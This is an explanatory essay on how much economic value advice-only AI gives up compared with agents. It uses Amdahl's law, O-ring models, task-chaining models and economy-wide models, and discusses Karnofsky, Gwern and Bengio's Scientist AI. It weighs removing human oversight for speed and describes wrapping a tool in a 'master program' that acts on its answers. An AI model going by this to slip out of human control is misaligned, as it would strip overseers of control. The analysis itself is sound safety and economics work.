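# Human execution as a limit on the economic value of advice-only AI

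## What advice-only AI is and why human action might limit its value

Advice-only AI is a system whose only output is information given to a person, such as an explanation, estimate, forecast or recommendation. It doesn't send messages, place orders or run code on anyone's behalf. Some writers call it "tool AI" or "non-autonomous AI". An agent is an AI system that carries out steps itself. Several researchers have proposed advice-only AI as a safer alternative to agents, reasoning that people are much less likely to lose control of a system that can only answer them.

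Critics and defenders disagree about how much economic value this safety would give up. Critics say that if people have to make every decision and carry out every action, work will move only as fast as people can, and the economy will never get much of what a very capable AI could add. Defenders answer that in the most valuable work the hard part is knowing what to do, and that plenty of people are available to do it.

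### One job from question to result

Suppose a small furniture maker's hinge supplier keeps delivering late. The manager asks an AI system which supplier to switch to. The system compares prices and delivery records, recommends one firm, and estimates an 85% chance that its deliveries will be reliable. The manager reads the recommendation, calls one of the firm's other customers to check it, considers cash flow, and decides to switch. The manager then has to negotiate terms, sign a contract, place the first order, cancel the old one, correct the stock records, and warn the workshop that the new hinges have different screw holes. A few weeks later, the manager finds out whether the hinges arrive on time.

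In this job, judgment is working out the facts about the suppliers and choosing one. Execution is carrying out that choice by hand, on a computer or through other people. Checking is the time the manager spends reading, verifying and approving what the AI system has said or done. Advice-only AI takes over much of the fact-finding but leaves the choice and all of the execution to the manager, and it adds some new checking. An agent could also write to the suppliers, negotiate within limits, place the order and update the records, but the manager would still have to check its work.

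Both sides take it for granted that the AI answers well. They disagree about the steps after the answer.

Companies can also build an agent that asks for approval before each important action, so the manager still makes the decision but the agent carries it out. Complaints about "humans in the loop" often mix two different delays: the time people take to approve an action, and the time they take to carry it out by typing, phoning and negotiating. Advice-only AI involves both delays, and an agent that asks for approval removes only the second.

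Advice is hard to separate from action when the AI's answer is a text or a design. Suppose the manager asks for a draft contract, a translation of the catalogue or a drawing of a new cabinet. The AI is still advice-only by the definition above, because it has produced only information. But the draft contract is most of what the manager would have paid a lawyer for, and the only step left may be to send it. Counting drafts, designs and program code as advice makes the category much larger economically than counting only estimates and recommendations.

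### Bottlenecks and complements

Human action might limit the value of AI advice in the way that a barista limits a café's sales. Suppose the till can take 40 orders an hour, but the only barista can make 30 drinks an hour. The café sells 30 drinks an hour, and it would still sell 30 if the owner bought a till that could take 120 orders. The barista is the bottleneck, the step that limits the output of the whole process, so improving other steps adds little.

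Now the owner hires a second barista, and sales go from 30 to 60 drinks an hour. With the old till, they would have gone only from 30 to 40. The fast till means that an extra barista adds 30 drinks an hour instead of 10. Economists call inputs like the till and the barista complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other.

Critics argue that advice-only AI produces answers faster than people can act on them, so its benefit is limited, much as a faster till doesn't help a café whose barista can't keep up. Defenders respond that a good decision can make the same amount of execution worth more. If the café adopts a new recipe for which customers will pay twice as much, its takings double without anyone working faster. Defenders can also point out that the owner can hire a second barista, since a bottleneck limits output only while the scarce step is hard to expand.

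### Karnofsky's tool and Gwern's reply

The dispute goes back to a phone call in May 2011 between Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer worried about AI risk. In the edited transcript and the emails that followed, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed a computer that would work out the consequences of possible actions and report them to a person. Karnofsky described it as two lines of code, one that computes a prediction from the data and a hypothetical action, and one that prints the prediction. Tallinn thought such a system was inherently unstable because anyone could attach a "trivial 'master' program" that kept asking it for the best next move and carried out each reply. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you connect the car to it, which he said no reasonable person would find easy or tempting, though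 companies have developed driverless cars.

A year later, Karnofsky (2012) drew the distinction more exactly in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a nonprofit that worked on AI risk. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the existing data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a user, with the likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas the agent executes the action. Since programmers can usually separate the calculation from the execution, Karnofsky expected that they could run very advanced AI as a tool, and judged that it could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" in that form.

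Karnofsky did not try to measure how useful advice-only AI would be. He did address the worry that people will build agents anyway in a race for power, and argued that this calls for security measures against reckless builders. His answer leaves out ordinary firms that simply want tasks done, such as placing orders on time. One commenter illustrated this commercial demand by comparing a map, which shows you the way to the airport, with a taxi driver, who takes you there. Karnofsky made a partial concession himself, suggesting that for the narrow task of collecting data, the AI could skip human review of particular steps once experience had shown that those steps work as intended.

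The independent writer Gwern gave the fullest reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argued first that acting makes a system more intelligent, because an AI that can choose its own data, computations and experiments learns better than one that cannot. That claim is about how to build capable AI and would need a separate inquiry. Gwern's economic argument is that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. It relies on Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up part of a process can never save more than the time that part took. In high-frequency trading, if a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, no improvement to the algorithm can make the whole process more than twice as fast. The gain from removing the overseer grows as the AI improves.

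Gwern's other main example is chess. In the late 1990s, strong players working with a chess program chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program proposed moves and the human picked among them. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, the human partner's mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick. In the 2011 call, Karnofsky had predicted that in any field a human-computer team would surpass human ability before a computer alone did. Chess passed through that stage within about a decade.

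These examples support a narrower conclusion about execution than the essay draws. Chess is evidence about judgment, because the human partner became a burden by choosing worse moves than the program. A player who copied the program's moves would have lost almost nothing by moving the pieces by hand. Trading does show that human execution causes delay, but microseconds determine who makes money there, and a furniture maker choosing a supplier doesn't need that speed.

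Gwern also gave an argument that does not depend on speed. People do not want advice about a route, Gwern wrote, because "we want to be at our destination". This seems right about what buyers prefer, but it does not show how much they would lose by settling for advice. Agents with a 10% advantage could drive tools out of a competitive market, yet a society that kept to tools would then give up only a small part of the gain. Gwern allowed that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but added that "the pressure will always be there".

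Asked about Gwern's essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak replied that tools and agents would specialize more than compete. Using GPT-3.5 as an example, he described a chatbot as a very large text predictor, which took 99.9% of the computation used to build the system, plus a light "adapter" that lets it hold a conversation or perform a task. Most of the intelligence has to come from predicting existing data because a training run of trillions of small steps cannot pause at each one to act in the world and wait for a result.

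In his reply, Barak answers Gwern's point about intelligence but concedes the economic one, saying that tools alone might not bring the same economic benefits and that humans need not always stay in the loop. The 99.9% figure may even support the critics' case. If turning a good adviser into an agent takes so little extra computation, a company that stops at advice saves almost nothing and forgoes whatever the action would have been worth.

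### Scientist AI and what its proposers expect from it

The most developed proposal for AI without agency is the "Scientist AI" described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It has two parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the data. An inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the plausible theories. The design is narrower than a chatbot confined to advice, since its basic output is a probability and it would need additional machinery to draft a contract, for example.

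In the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues propose, the system forms competing theories and suggests the experiments likely to reduce uncertainty the most. Humans then perform or simulate those experiments, and the results go back into the system as data.

Laboratory work limits the pace of this cycle to some extent, as a bottleneck argument would predict, but well-chosen experiments can reduce the amount of laboratory work needed. Suppose that exactly one of 16 equally likely theories is true. A scientist who tests them one at a time may need 15 experiments, while one who can find experiments that each rule out half of the remaining theories needs four. Better judgment replaces some of the execution in this case, whereas the fast till could not replace any of the barista's work. It is unclear how often real research allows experiments that divide the theories so cleanly.

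The 2025 paper is optimistic but unspecific about the economic usefulness of advice-only AI. It grants that many of the tasks people perform require agency, but argues that society could still reap "many of the benefits of AI", and gives science and healthcare as the main examples. To explain why companies race to build human-level AI, it cites an estimate of about 10 quadrillion US dollars for the technology's net present value. That estimate covers human-level AI as a whole, so it can't be used to work out the value of advice alone.

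In its 2026 statements, Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has moved away from advice-only AI as a complete product. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) still expect an honest predictor to be "very useful" for forecasting, generating hypotheses and scientific work. They add that any agency the system needs will go into separate code that people can audit, and that the predictor will be used to block harmful actions. LawZero's press statement for the same work, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says the predictor is expected to serve as a guardrail on other AI systems and to accelerate research, and describes agentic extensions as a current research direction.

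Bengio was franker in an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Bengio said that earlier presentations had focused on predictors without goals, but "what the world is demanding and building are these agents". LawZero therefore plans to build an agentic Scientist AI after the guardrail. The system would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, and choose actions on that basis. This is close to Tallinn's 2011 master program, except that LawZero is adopting the design on purpose and adding safety conditions.

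Bengio thought that early versions of a safer but less capable system would still find buyers where reliability matters most; an interviewer had suggested banking and the military. Bengio also doubted that there would be any loss of capability in the end. However, Bengio was proposing the system, which was still mostly theory, and no measured gain supports these expectations. Bengio had been less hopeful about the market at Davos the year before, saying that companies were pouring resources into agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck" (Fortune, 2026).

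So Bengio does not now rely on the strongest version of the defenders' case. That version has to rest on Karnofsky's description of advice-only AI as "extraordinarily useful", on the scientific uses that Bengio and colleagues describe, and on any evidence about where the value in skilled work comes from.

### Two claims that evidence can test

To compare the two positions, hold the underlying model fixed and vary only what people allow it to do. Let V₀ be the value of some body of work without AI, V₁ its value when people receive the model's advice and do everything else themselves, and V₂ its value when the same model may also act, after subtracting the cost of its mistakes. The share of the possible gain that advice alone captures is then

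s = (V₁ − V₀) / (V₂ − V₀).

Critics claim that s is small across most valuable work and shrinks as models improve, because the human steps take as long as before. Defenders claim that s is close to one in high-value work and stays there, because results depend mainly on what people choose to do, and enough people are available to carry it out.

The furniture maker example shows how much estimates of advice's value can vary for a single job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that switching suppliers used to take the manager 12 hours, and that it takes seven with good advice and two with an agent. Measured in hours saved, advice captures half of the gain. Now suppose that the manager alone would have picked a bad supplier, and that the right one saves the firm £40,000 a year by preventing production stoppages. If the manager's time is worth £40 an hour, advice is worth £40,200 in the first year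 and the agent £40,400, so advice captures more than 99% of the gain. The dispute is largely about which of these two calculations better reflects everyday work.

The critics' case would be stronger if skilled workers spent most of their hours on execution that they cannot easily hand to someone else. It would also be stronger if people who received excellent advice got little more done, or failed to act on it, while people who handed the same task to an agent got far more done. A company with good recommendations that nobody has had time to carry out is evidence for the critics. The defenders' case would be stronger if advice improved the results of important decisions even where it saved no time, or if letting the same model act added little further benefit. Evidence for this side includes a company whose capable staff are busy carrying out the wrong project.

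## Models of a single job: how much the human steps can hold back

One way to estimate s, the share of the gain that advice alone captures, is to list the steps of a single job and work out what happens when AI takes over some of them. Economists and computer scientists have several models for this, and the estimate of s depends heavily on how the steps combine in the model chosen.

### Amdahl's law

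Suppose replacing a firm's accounting software takes one employee 100 hours. The employee spends 60 hours working out what the firm needs and comparing packages, and the other 40 on execution: transferring the old records, setting up the accounts and training colleagues.

Let p be the share of the old time that AI speeds up, which is 0.6 here, and let m be the number of times faster that part becomes. If the old total is 1, the part without AI still takes 1 − p and the part with AI takes p/m. Output per hour is the inverse of time per job, so it rises by a factor of

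1 / ((1 − p) + p/m).

This is Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If AI advice makes the analysis five times faster, the job takes 52 hours and the employee can do 1.9 times as many jobs. If the advice is instant, the job takes 40 hours and the factor is 2.5. No further improvement in the advice can raise it, because the 40 hours of execution remain. (Gwern makes a small slip when applying the law. Eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by up to 11%, not 10%, since 1/0.9 is 1.11.)

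Checking the advice lowers the gain. If the employee needs 10 hours to read and verify it, the job takes 50 hours instead of the original 100, so output only doubles.

Now suppose an agent moves the records and sets up the accounts, which is three quarters of the execution. The employee still trains colleagues for 10 hours. Checking takes, say, 20 hours, because there is more to verify. The job now takes 30 hours, and output rises 3.3-fold.

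The same hours give two values for s. A firm that replaces its software once cares about the hours saved, and advice saves 50 of the 70 that the agent would save, or 71%. A consultancy with a queue of clients cares about how many jobs it can finish. Advice raises its output from 1 to 2, while the agent raises it to 3.3, so advice captures 43% of the agent's gain. Critics tend to have the consultancy in mind when they talk about growth.

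Amdahl's law also supports the critics' prediction that s falls as models improve. Suppose a later agent can train the colleagues too, and checking takes half as long in both arrangements. The job then takes 45 hours with advice and 10 with the agent. Advice still saves 61% as many hours as the agent does, but it produces only 14% of the agent's gain in output.

However, the agent's advantage depends on its work being quick to check. In the original example, an agent whose work took 40 hours to check would be no better than advice.

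### Trading and chess

Gwern's trading example is the case p = 0.5. A human overseer accounts for half of the delay, so a faster program can at most double the overall speed. Suppose the program and the overseer each take one second. Removing the overseer at the start would double the speed. Once the program is ten times faster, removing the overseer cuts the delay from 1.1 seconds to 0.1, an elevenfold gain. Gwern concludes that a firm might then accept an agent that is worse than the overseer in many other respects.

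In trading, the fastest firm can take the whole profit, so a firm at half the speed of its rivals might earn nothing from excellent advice, and s would be close to zero. But the firm must subtract the agents' costs. Gwern cites the trading firm Knight Capital's losses as an example of what can happen when too few people are in the process to stop a faulty program quickly.

Chess is at the other extreme. A player who thinks for three minutes and takes two seconds to move the piece spends about 1% of the time on execution. With instant advice from a chess program, the player could move 91 times as fast. In a long game, the result depends on the quality of the moves far more than on speed, so advice captures almost the whole gain as long as the player follows it. According to Gwern, human partners in computer-assisted chess now mostly prepare the program's openings.

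Few jobs are like either case. An accountant won't lose a client by being a second late, but filing a tax return takes more steps than moving one piece.

### When every step has to go right

Amdahl's law accounts for time but not quality, so it misses errors like a misclick in chess, which takes no time but can lose the game. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) models work in which a mistake in any of several tasks can spoil the product. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this model, the qualities of the steps multiply. If a job has ten steps and each goes right 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

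Suppose that five of the ten steps are judgment and five are execution, and that perfect advice removes every mistake from the judgment steps. The job's chance of success then rises from 35% to 0.9⁵, or 59%. A flawless agent that also handled the execution would raise it to 100%, so advice achieves only 37% of the possible gain even though it fixes half of the steps.

That result depends on mistakes being spread evenly between execution and judgment steps. If people instead carry out each execution step correctly 99% of the time but get each judgment step right only 80% of the time, the job succeeds 31% of the time without AI. Perfect advice raises this to 95%, which achieves 93% of the gain possible with the flawless agent. If most of the ruinous mistakes are bad decisions, the O-ring model supports defenders of advice-only AI just as well as it supports critics, who often use it to argue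 that one human step can ruin the whole job.

Kremer showed that firms will tend to group careful workers together, because one person's reliability is worth more when colleagues are reliable too. Advice is likewise worth more when the people following it execute reliably. In a job with five judgment steps and five execution steps, advice might raise the success rate of each judgment step from 90% to 100%. If people execute each of the other steps correctly 99% of the time, that advice raises the job's success rate by 39 percentage points. If they execute each one correctly only 70% of the time, it adds 7 points.

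Advice also gives people more time for the steps that remain. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) added this effect to Kremer's model in *O-Ring Automation*. In their version, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among the steps. When a machine takes over some steps, the worker spends the same hours on the remaining ones and does each one better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

A newsletter article by aleximas, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the algebra. Let the worker have h hours for n steps, and let a be the quality that one hour buys. Each step gets h/n hours, so output is (ah/n)ⁿ. If machines of quality θ take over k steps, output becomes

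θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

When five of ten steps are automated, the worker spends twice as long on each remaining step and does it twice as well. Output rises as long as the machine is more than half as good as the worker was at the automated steps, so even mediocre AI can improve the job.

This is probably too generous, because the formula lets quality keep doubling, and a step that already goes right 90% of the time can't become twice as reliable. A more cautious assumption is that doubling the time halves the chance of a mistake. Each of the five execution steps then goes right 95% of the time instead of 90%. With perfect advice, the job succeeds 77% of the time, compared with 59% when people gain nothing from the extra time.

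Whether execution improves this way depends on the work. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a manager who spends less time on scheduling and more on a difficult negotiation, and a lawyer who moves from reviewing documents to thinking about strategy. Negotiation and strategy benefit from more attention. Someone given twice as long to transfer accounting records might catch a few more errors, but beyond that the extra time adds little.

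The employee can spend each freed hour either on a second job, which gives the extra output in Amdahl's law, or on the first job, which gives the higher success rate. Adding the two gains together would therefore count the same hours twice.

Agents also free up time. Suppose an agent takes over three of the five execution steps, leaving the person two steps and five times the original time for each. On the same assumption about mistakes, the person gets each step right 98% of the time. If the agent makes no mistakes, the job succeeds 96% of the time. If the agent gets each of its steps right 90% of the time, the job succeeds only 70% of the time, below the 77% with advice alone. The agent has to get each step right about 93% of the time to match advice on quality, though a firm might accept a lower success rate to save hours.

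Gans and Goldfarb also found that automating one step changes the return to automating others, so firms may do best to adopt several tools at once. This is a reason not to stop at AI that only gives advice. In an example from aleximas, a firm can automate one task for $10 million. The firm saves the whole wage if that task is the last one a person does in the job, but it still has to employ the worker if 19 other human tasks remain. In any job that involves execution, a firm that uses only advice still has human tasks left, so it can't save the whole wage.

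### Free analysis and scarce hands

In Amdahl's law, every job needs fixed amounts of analysis and execution. In real jobs, more of one can often replace some of the other. For example, the scientist with 16 theories to test did more analysis and so needed less laboratory work.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how far more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, it can't do so at all. Between 0 and 1, it can do so partly, but every task remains essential, so even an infinite amount of analysis gives only finite output. Such tasks are weak links. At σ = 1 or above, an infinite amount of any one task would make output infinite, which is implausible for most jobs.

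Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use weak links to simulate the growth of whole economies, but their formula also works for a single job. Suppose that AI makes a share p of the tasks free and unlimited, where p is their share of the job's cost. The workers who used to do those tasks move to the others, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − p) times as much labor. The unlimited tasks also partly make up for the scarcity of the rest, which multiplies output by a further (1 − p)^(−σ/(1−σ)). Multiplying the two effects gives the total gain:

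(1 − p)^(−1/(1−σ)).

At σ = 0 this becomes 1/(1 − p), which is Amdahl's law with instant analysis. If the workers can't move, the first effect disappears and the gain is only (1 − p)^(−σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 0 that equals 1, which means no gain, as when a café buys a faster till but still has one barista.

For a job in which analysis makes up 60% of the cost, the formulas give these increases in output when analysis becomes free:

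| Elasticity σ | Workers move to the remaining tasks | Workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 times | no change |
| 0.3 | 3.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 6.3 times | 2.5 times |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ. They chose it for tasks across a whole industry or economy, and the value within one job could be higher or lower.

Whether workers can move between tasks makes a 2.5-fold difference at every value of σ in the table. The employee replacing the accounting software moves easily, finishing the comparison early and starting on the records. Specialists often can't switch like this. If AI gives a hospital's diagnosticians instant answers, the hospital doesn't gain any nurses that week. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, covers both extremes. By default it lets people move freely between tasks, but according to its documentation,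 slow movement holds growth back more. The concern about a shortage of people to carry out decisions is therefore strongest when those people and the analysts have different skills, at least until firms have had time to hire and retrain.

The scarce task can be judgment rather than execution. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Judgment is the bottleneck in that example, so good advice would relieve it.

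The table probably overstates the gains in its lower rows. A job can exceed the 2.5-times gain given by Amdahl's law only by using more analysis for each hour of execution, and somebody has to read that analysis. The tenth report comparing accounting packages may take as long to read as the first. The formulas count no time for reading the reports, so they omit the checking time that cut the earlier gain from 2.5 times to 2.

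### Chains of AI steps

The amount of checking depends on how often work passes between the AI and a person, though the examples so far have treated checking as a single block of hours. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or give it to AI and spend time writing a prompt and checking the result. If each attempt with AI takes t minutes of the person's time and succeeds with probability q, the expected time is t/q, because the person tries again until the result is right.

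The AI can also do several adjacent steps in a row, which Demirer and colleagues call a chain. The person checks only the final output, but the chain succeeds only if every step in it does. Its expected human time is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qᵣ),

where t is the time to prompt and check the last step and the q's are the success rates of all the steps.

One of their examples has three steps. Reading the units as minutes:

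| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm considers each step separately, the person should do the first two by hand and give the third to AI, which takes 25 + 6 + 4/0.9, or 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three as a chain, the expected time is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The AI does the second step even though it usually fails at it, because giving that step to a person would break the chain.

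Demirer and colleagues use this to explain why firms might give AI a step that people do better. The example also shows how a ban on AI action could slow the job down. If the second step is an action, such as requesting a document from a supplier, a firm using advice-only AI has to give that step back to the person. The three-step chain is then no longer possible, and the best arrangement again takes 35.4 minutes, which is almost 20 minutes longer than with the chain, even though the step itself takes a person only six minutes.

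With advice-only AI, a chain of AI steps breaks wherever a person has to act between two pieces of analysis. Demirer and colleagues describe a data scientist who has to find data, run an analysis and draft a report. An agent can do all three steps before the data scientist checks the report. Advice-only AI can write the database query and the analysis code but can't run either. The data scientist has to run the query, give the results to the AI, run the code it writes, and return those results before getting a draft. Running the code may take seconds, but each handover interrupts the data scientist and adds something to copy, explain or check.

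A ban on action reduces an AI's value much less when all of the action comes at the end of the job. An AI can read a client's old contracts, look for problems and draft a new contract without interruption. Sending the contract is the only step the ban prevents, and a lawyer can do that after checking the draft.

The order of steps also affects how much time AI saves. In another example, Demirer and colleagues take two steps that suit AI fairly well (each 8 minutes by hand, 6 to prompt and check, 70% success) and two that don't (each 6 minutes by hand, 3.5 to prompt and check, 30% success). If the two kinds alternate, AI saves nothing and the job takes 28 minutes by hand. If the two suitable steps are adjacent, the AI can do them as a chain and the total falls to about 24 minutes. An earlier draft of the paper compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does the background research, slides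 and examples in one block before class, while a tutor alternates between preparing material and responding to the student. Advice-only AI should be a better substitute for an agent in work that resembles lecturing.

Some evidence suggests that people use AI in chains. Demirer and colleagues combined lists of job tasks with data from the AI company Anthropic on which tasks its AI carries out. The tasks AI does are next to each other more often than they would be by chance, and AI is more likely to do a given kind of step when it also does the neighboring ones. The researchers took the order of steps from practitioners' descriptions of business processes in one dataset and from a language model in the other. The findings support the idea that adjacency matters, but they don't measure how much time the chains save.

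The model also implies that agents may gain their advantage suddenly. In a two-step example, the AI succeeds at an easy step with probability α and at a hard one with probability α¹¹, so α measures the AI's quality. A person takes eight minutes to do the easy step and six to do the hard one. The firm does best without AI when α is below 0.5, by giving AI only the easy step when α is between 0.5 and about 0.92, and by chaining the two steps when α is higher.

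Suppose again that the hard step is an action, so advice-only AI can't do it. This makes no difference to the firm until α reaches 0.92, because below that the firm wouldn't give the step to AI anyway. The job takes 14 minutes by hand. With a perfect AI, it takes ten minutes with advice and four with a chain, so advice captures only 40% of the possible saving, where before the threshold it captured all of it. A firm that compares advice with agents just before the threshold could conclude that letting AI act adds nothing, and be badly wrong about the next model.

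The three-step example leaves out the damage agents can do when they fail. Its chain succeeds about a quarter of the time, so the person sees almost three failed attempts for each success. In the model, the only loss from a failure is the time spent checking it and trying again. That is reasonable for a draft, which the person can delete, but not for a wrong order or an email to the wrong customer. If the average failed attempt did damage worth more than about seven minutes of the person's time, the chain would lose its whole advantage over working with advice.

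### When the job itself changes

Each model so far takes the list of tasks as given, but good advice can change that list. Demirer and colleagues leave out the creation and disappearance of steps, and Jones and Tonetti treat a new technology as a new way of doing an old task. In the software example, the AI might find that the firm's current package already has the missing feature, so the firm would not need to move records or train anyone.

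Suppose this happens in one case out of four, and that without AI the employee would have replaced the software every time. With advice, the employee spends 10 hours checking the recommendation and, in three cases out of four, 40 hours on execution, for an average of 40 hours. With an agent, the employee spends the same 10 hours checking the recommendation and, in three cases out of four, 20 hours checking the agent's actions and training colleagues, for an average of 25 hours. Advice now saves 80% as many hours as the agent, up from 71%, because execution matters less when some of the work is avoided altogether.

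Cheap analysis can also add tasks. A manager who can compare accounting packages for almost nothing may start asking for comparisons of payroll systems, insurers and office suppliers. Each comparison takes time to read, and acting on any good recommendation adds work. These extra projects may be worth doing, but they worsen the firm's shortage of people to carry them out.

Amdahl's law also assumes that no two steps happen at the same time. When analysis and execution overlap, speeding up the analysis saves less time. On a building site, for example, construction can continue while an engineer does the calculations for later stages. If the calculations take 60 hours and the construction takes 40 hours alongside them, the project takes 60 hours. Instant calculations would shorten it to 40, a speed-up of 1.5 times. If the same steps happened one after the other, the project would go from 100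 hours to 40, a speed-up of 2.5 times.

Dividing the execution among several people has the opposite effect. If four people share the 40 hours of work on the new accounting software, they can finish in 10. With another 10 hours for checking the advice, the project takes 20 hours from start to finish, compared with 30 for one employee using the agent. The firm still pays for 50 hours of work, and a firm with an agent could hire helpers too. But extra people can remove a delay that looks fixed in a model with only one worker.

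The cost of those people depends on how the firm designs their jobs. The long-run version of Demirer and colleagues' model lets firms divide a job between workers with different skills and wages. Suppose a specialist who earns £60 an hour does the analysis and checking, and a clerk who earns £20 an hour does the execution. Without AI, the software job costs £4,400. With advice, the specialist works for 10 hours and the clerk for 40, which costs £1,400. With the agent, the specialist works for 20 hours and the clerk for 10. The total is the same because the agent saves £600 of the clerk's time on execution but adds £600 of the specialist's time on checking.

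This is the simplest form of the defenders' argument that there are plenty of people to carry out the work. It holds only if checking an agent requires the specialist. If the clerk can do the 10 extra hours of checking, the agent lowers the cost to £1,000. The argument also doesn't apply when the execution itself needs an expert, as surgery does.

Dividing a job also takes time, because someone has to explain the work to the next person. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a professor who wipes the board in the middle of a lecture. A cheaper worker could do it, but finding and instructing one would cost more than having the professor do it. Plenty of execution consists of small tasks like this, which stay with the expert even when cheaper help is available.

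AI might reduce the losses from these handovers without taking any action itself. In the model in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), AI that automates nothing can still lead firms to reorganize jobs by reducing the loss of context between workers. An advice-only system could reduce this loss by writing the clerk's instructions and answering the clerk's questions, so that the specialist doesn't have to.

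## Models of a whole economy with and without AI that acts

A model of one job takes the number of people and machines as given. In a model of a whole economy, firms can build more computers, workers can change occupations, and research can make everyone more productive over time. These responses tend to favor agents, because firms can add computers much faster than a country can add people, and a person has to act on advice before it produces anything. The size of the advantage depends on what economists assume about the work people still do.

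### Advisers and workers in one labor market

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) compares an economy whose AI can only advise with one whose AI can also do the work. In the model, each person has enough time to attempt one job, such as drafting a contract or handling a customer's complaint. Every job contains a problem whose difficulty is a random number between 0 and 1. Someone with knowledge 0.4 can solve any problem up to that difficulty, so they complete 40% of jobs alone. A completed job is worth 1 and a failed job is worth 0.

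Firms do better by dividing people into workers, who attempt jobs, and solvers, who answer the workers' questions. Each question takes a share h of a solver's time, even if the solver doesn't know the answer. Workers with knowledge z get stuck on a fraction 1 − z of their jobs, so one solver can help 1/(h(1 − z)) workers, or 3.3 when h = 0.5 and z = 0.4. If the solver has knowledge 0.9, this team completes three jobs, while the same people working separately would complete about 2.2.

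Now add an AI with knowledge 0.85, and let firms run as many copies as their computing power allows. If the AI can only advise, it can only be a solver. A person who would complete 40% of jobs alone completes 85% with its help, and would complete 100% with a perfect adviser. But a person can't complete more than one job with any adviser, because the job takes all of their time. An agent can attempt jobs itself, so ten agents working alone complete 8.5 jobs and 100 complete 85, without using any human time.

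Ide and Talamàs prove that total output is strictly higher with AI agents than with advice-only AI whenever computing power is plentiful compared with human time. If AI may only advise, any remaining computers sit idle once everyone who wants advice has it.

The equations give the size of the difference for any particular case, which the proof does not. The figures below are for a case that Ide and Talamàs illustrate, in which h is 0.5, people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the AI's knowledge is 0.85. They also assume enough computing power for three copies of the AI per person.

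| | No AI | Advice-only AI | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of the least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Income of the most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| Average income from work | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Total output per person | 0.69 | 0.87 | 3.26 |

Advice raises total output by about a quarter and uses only 8% of the AI copies, while agents raise output almost fivefold. The share of the possible gain that advice captures, s, is therefore about 7%, and would be about 2% with ten copies per person. As the critics argue, better advice wouldn't help much, because even a perfect adviser can't raise output per person above 1.

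However, most people in this economy would earn less with agents than with advice. An agent can produce 0.85 by working alone, so a firm that uses it as an adviser has to pay at least that much. Advice-only AI has no other use, so its price falls to zero, and the least knowledgeable person keeps the whole 0.85. The top experts would earn more with agents, because free advice competes with their own and agents give each of them about 13 cheap workers to supervise. Nearly all of the extra output from agents goes to the owners of the computers. A government could tax those owners and give everyone a higher income than they would have with advice-only AI, but the model doesn't include a government.

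The fivefold gain depends on Ide and Talamàs's assumption that useful jobs outnumber the people and machines available, and that each job is worth as much as the last. If clients needed only a fixed number of contracts, the hundredth agent would add almost nothing. In an extension where computing power exceeds the available work, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed.

The model also leaves out the main value that defenders of advice-only AI claim for it. In the model, an adviser can help a worker finish a job but can't point the worker to one worth ten times as much. The furniture maker who avoids a bad supplier would count as having completed one job, the same as a clerk who answers one complaint. The model also includes no time for checking agents' work, even though they fail at 15% of the jobs they attempt alone.

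### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

Ide and Talamàs hold the amount of computing power and the AI's knowledge fixed. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organization RAND, lets investment and research change the economy over 20 years. In the "Tool World", AI only helps people, and output is

Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65,

where K is capital such as buildings and machines, L is the number of human workers and A is the level of technology. In the "Agent World", AI systems join the workforce, so output is

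Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωN))^0.65,

where N is the number of agents and ω is the number of human workers that each one can replace, from 1 to 10. The number of agents grows as the economy buys computers and as computers get cheaper.

Technology improves through research. Each year A rises by

λ × R × A^0.45,

where R is the amount of research effort and λ is a constant that Sytsma sets so that A initially grows by 0.9% a year. Because the exponent is below 1, the same research effort produces slower percentage growth as technology advances. A tool makes each human researcher between 1.1 and 1.9 times as productive. An agent does the research of between one and 20 people, and the economy can keep adding agents.

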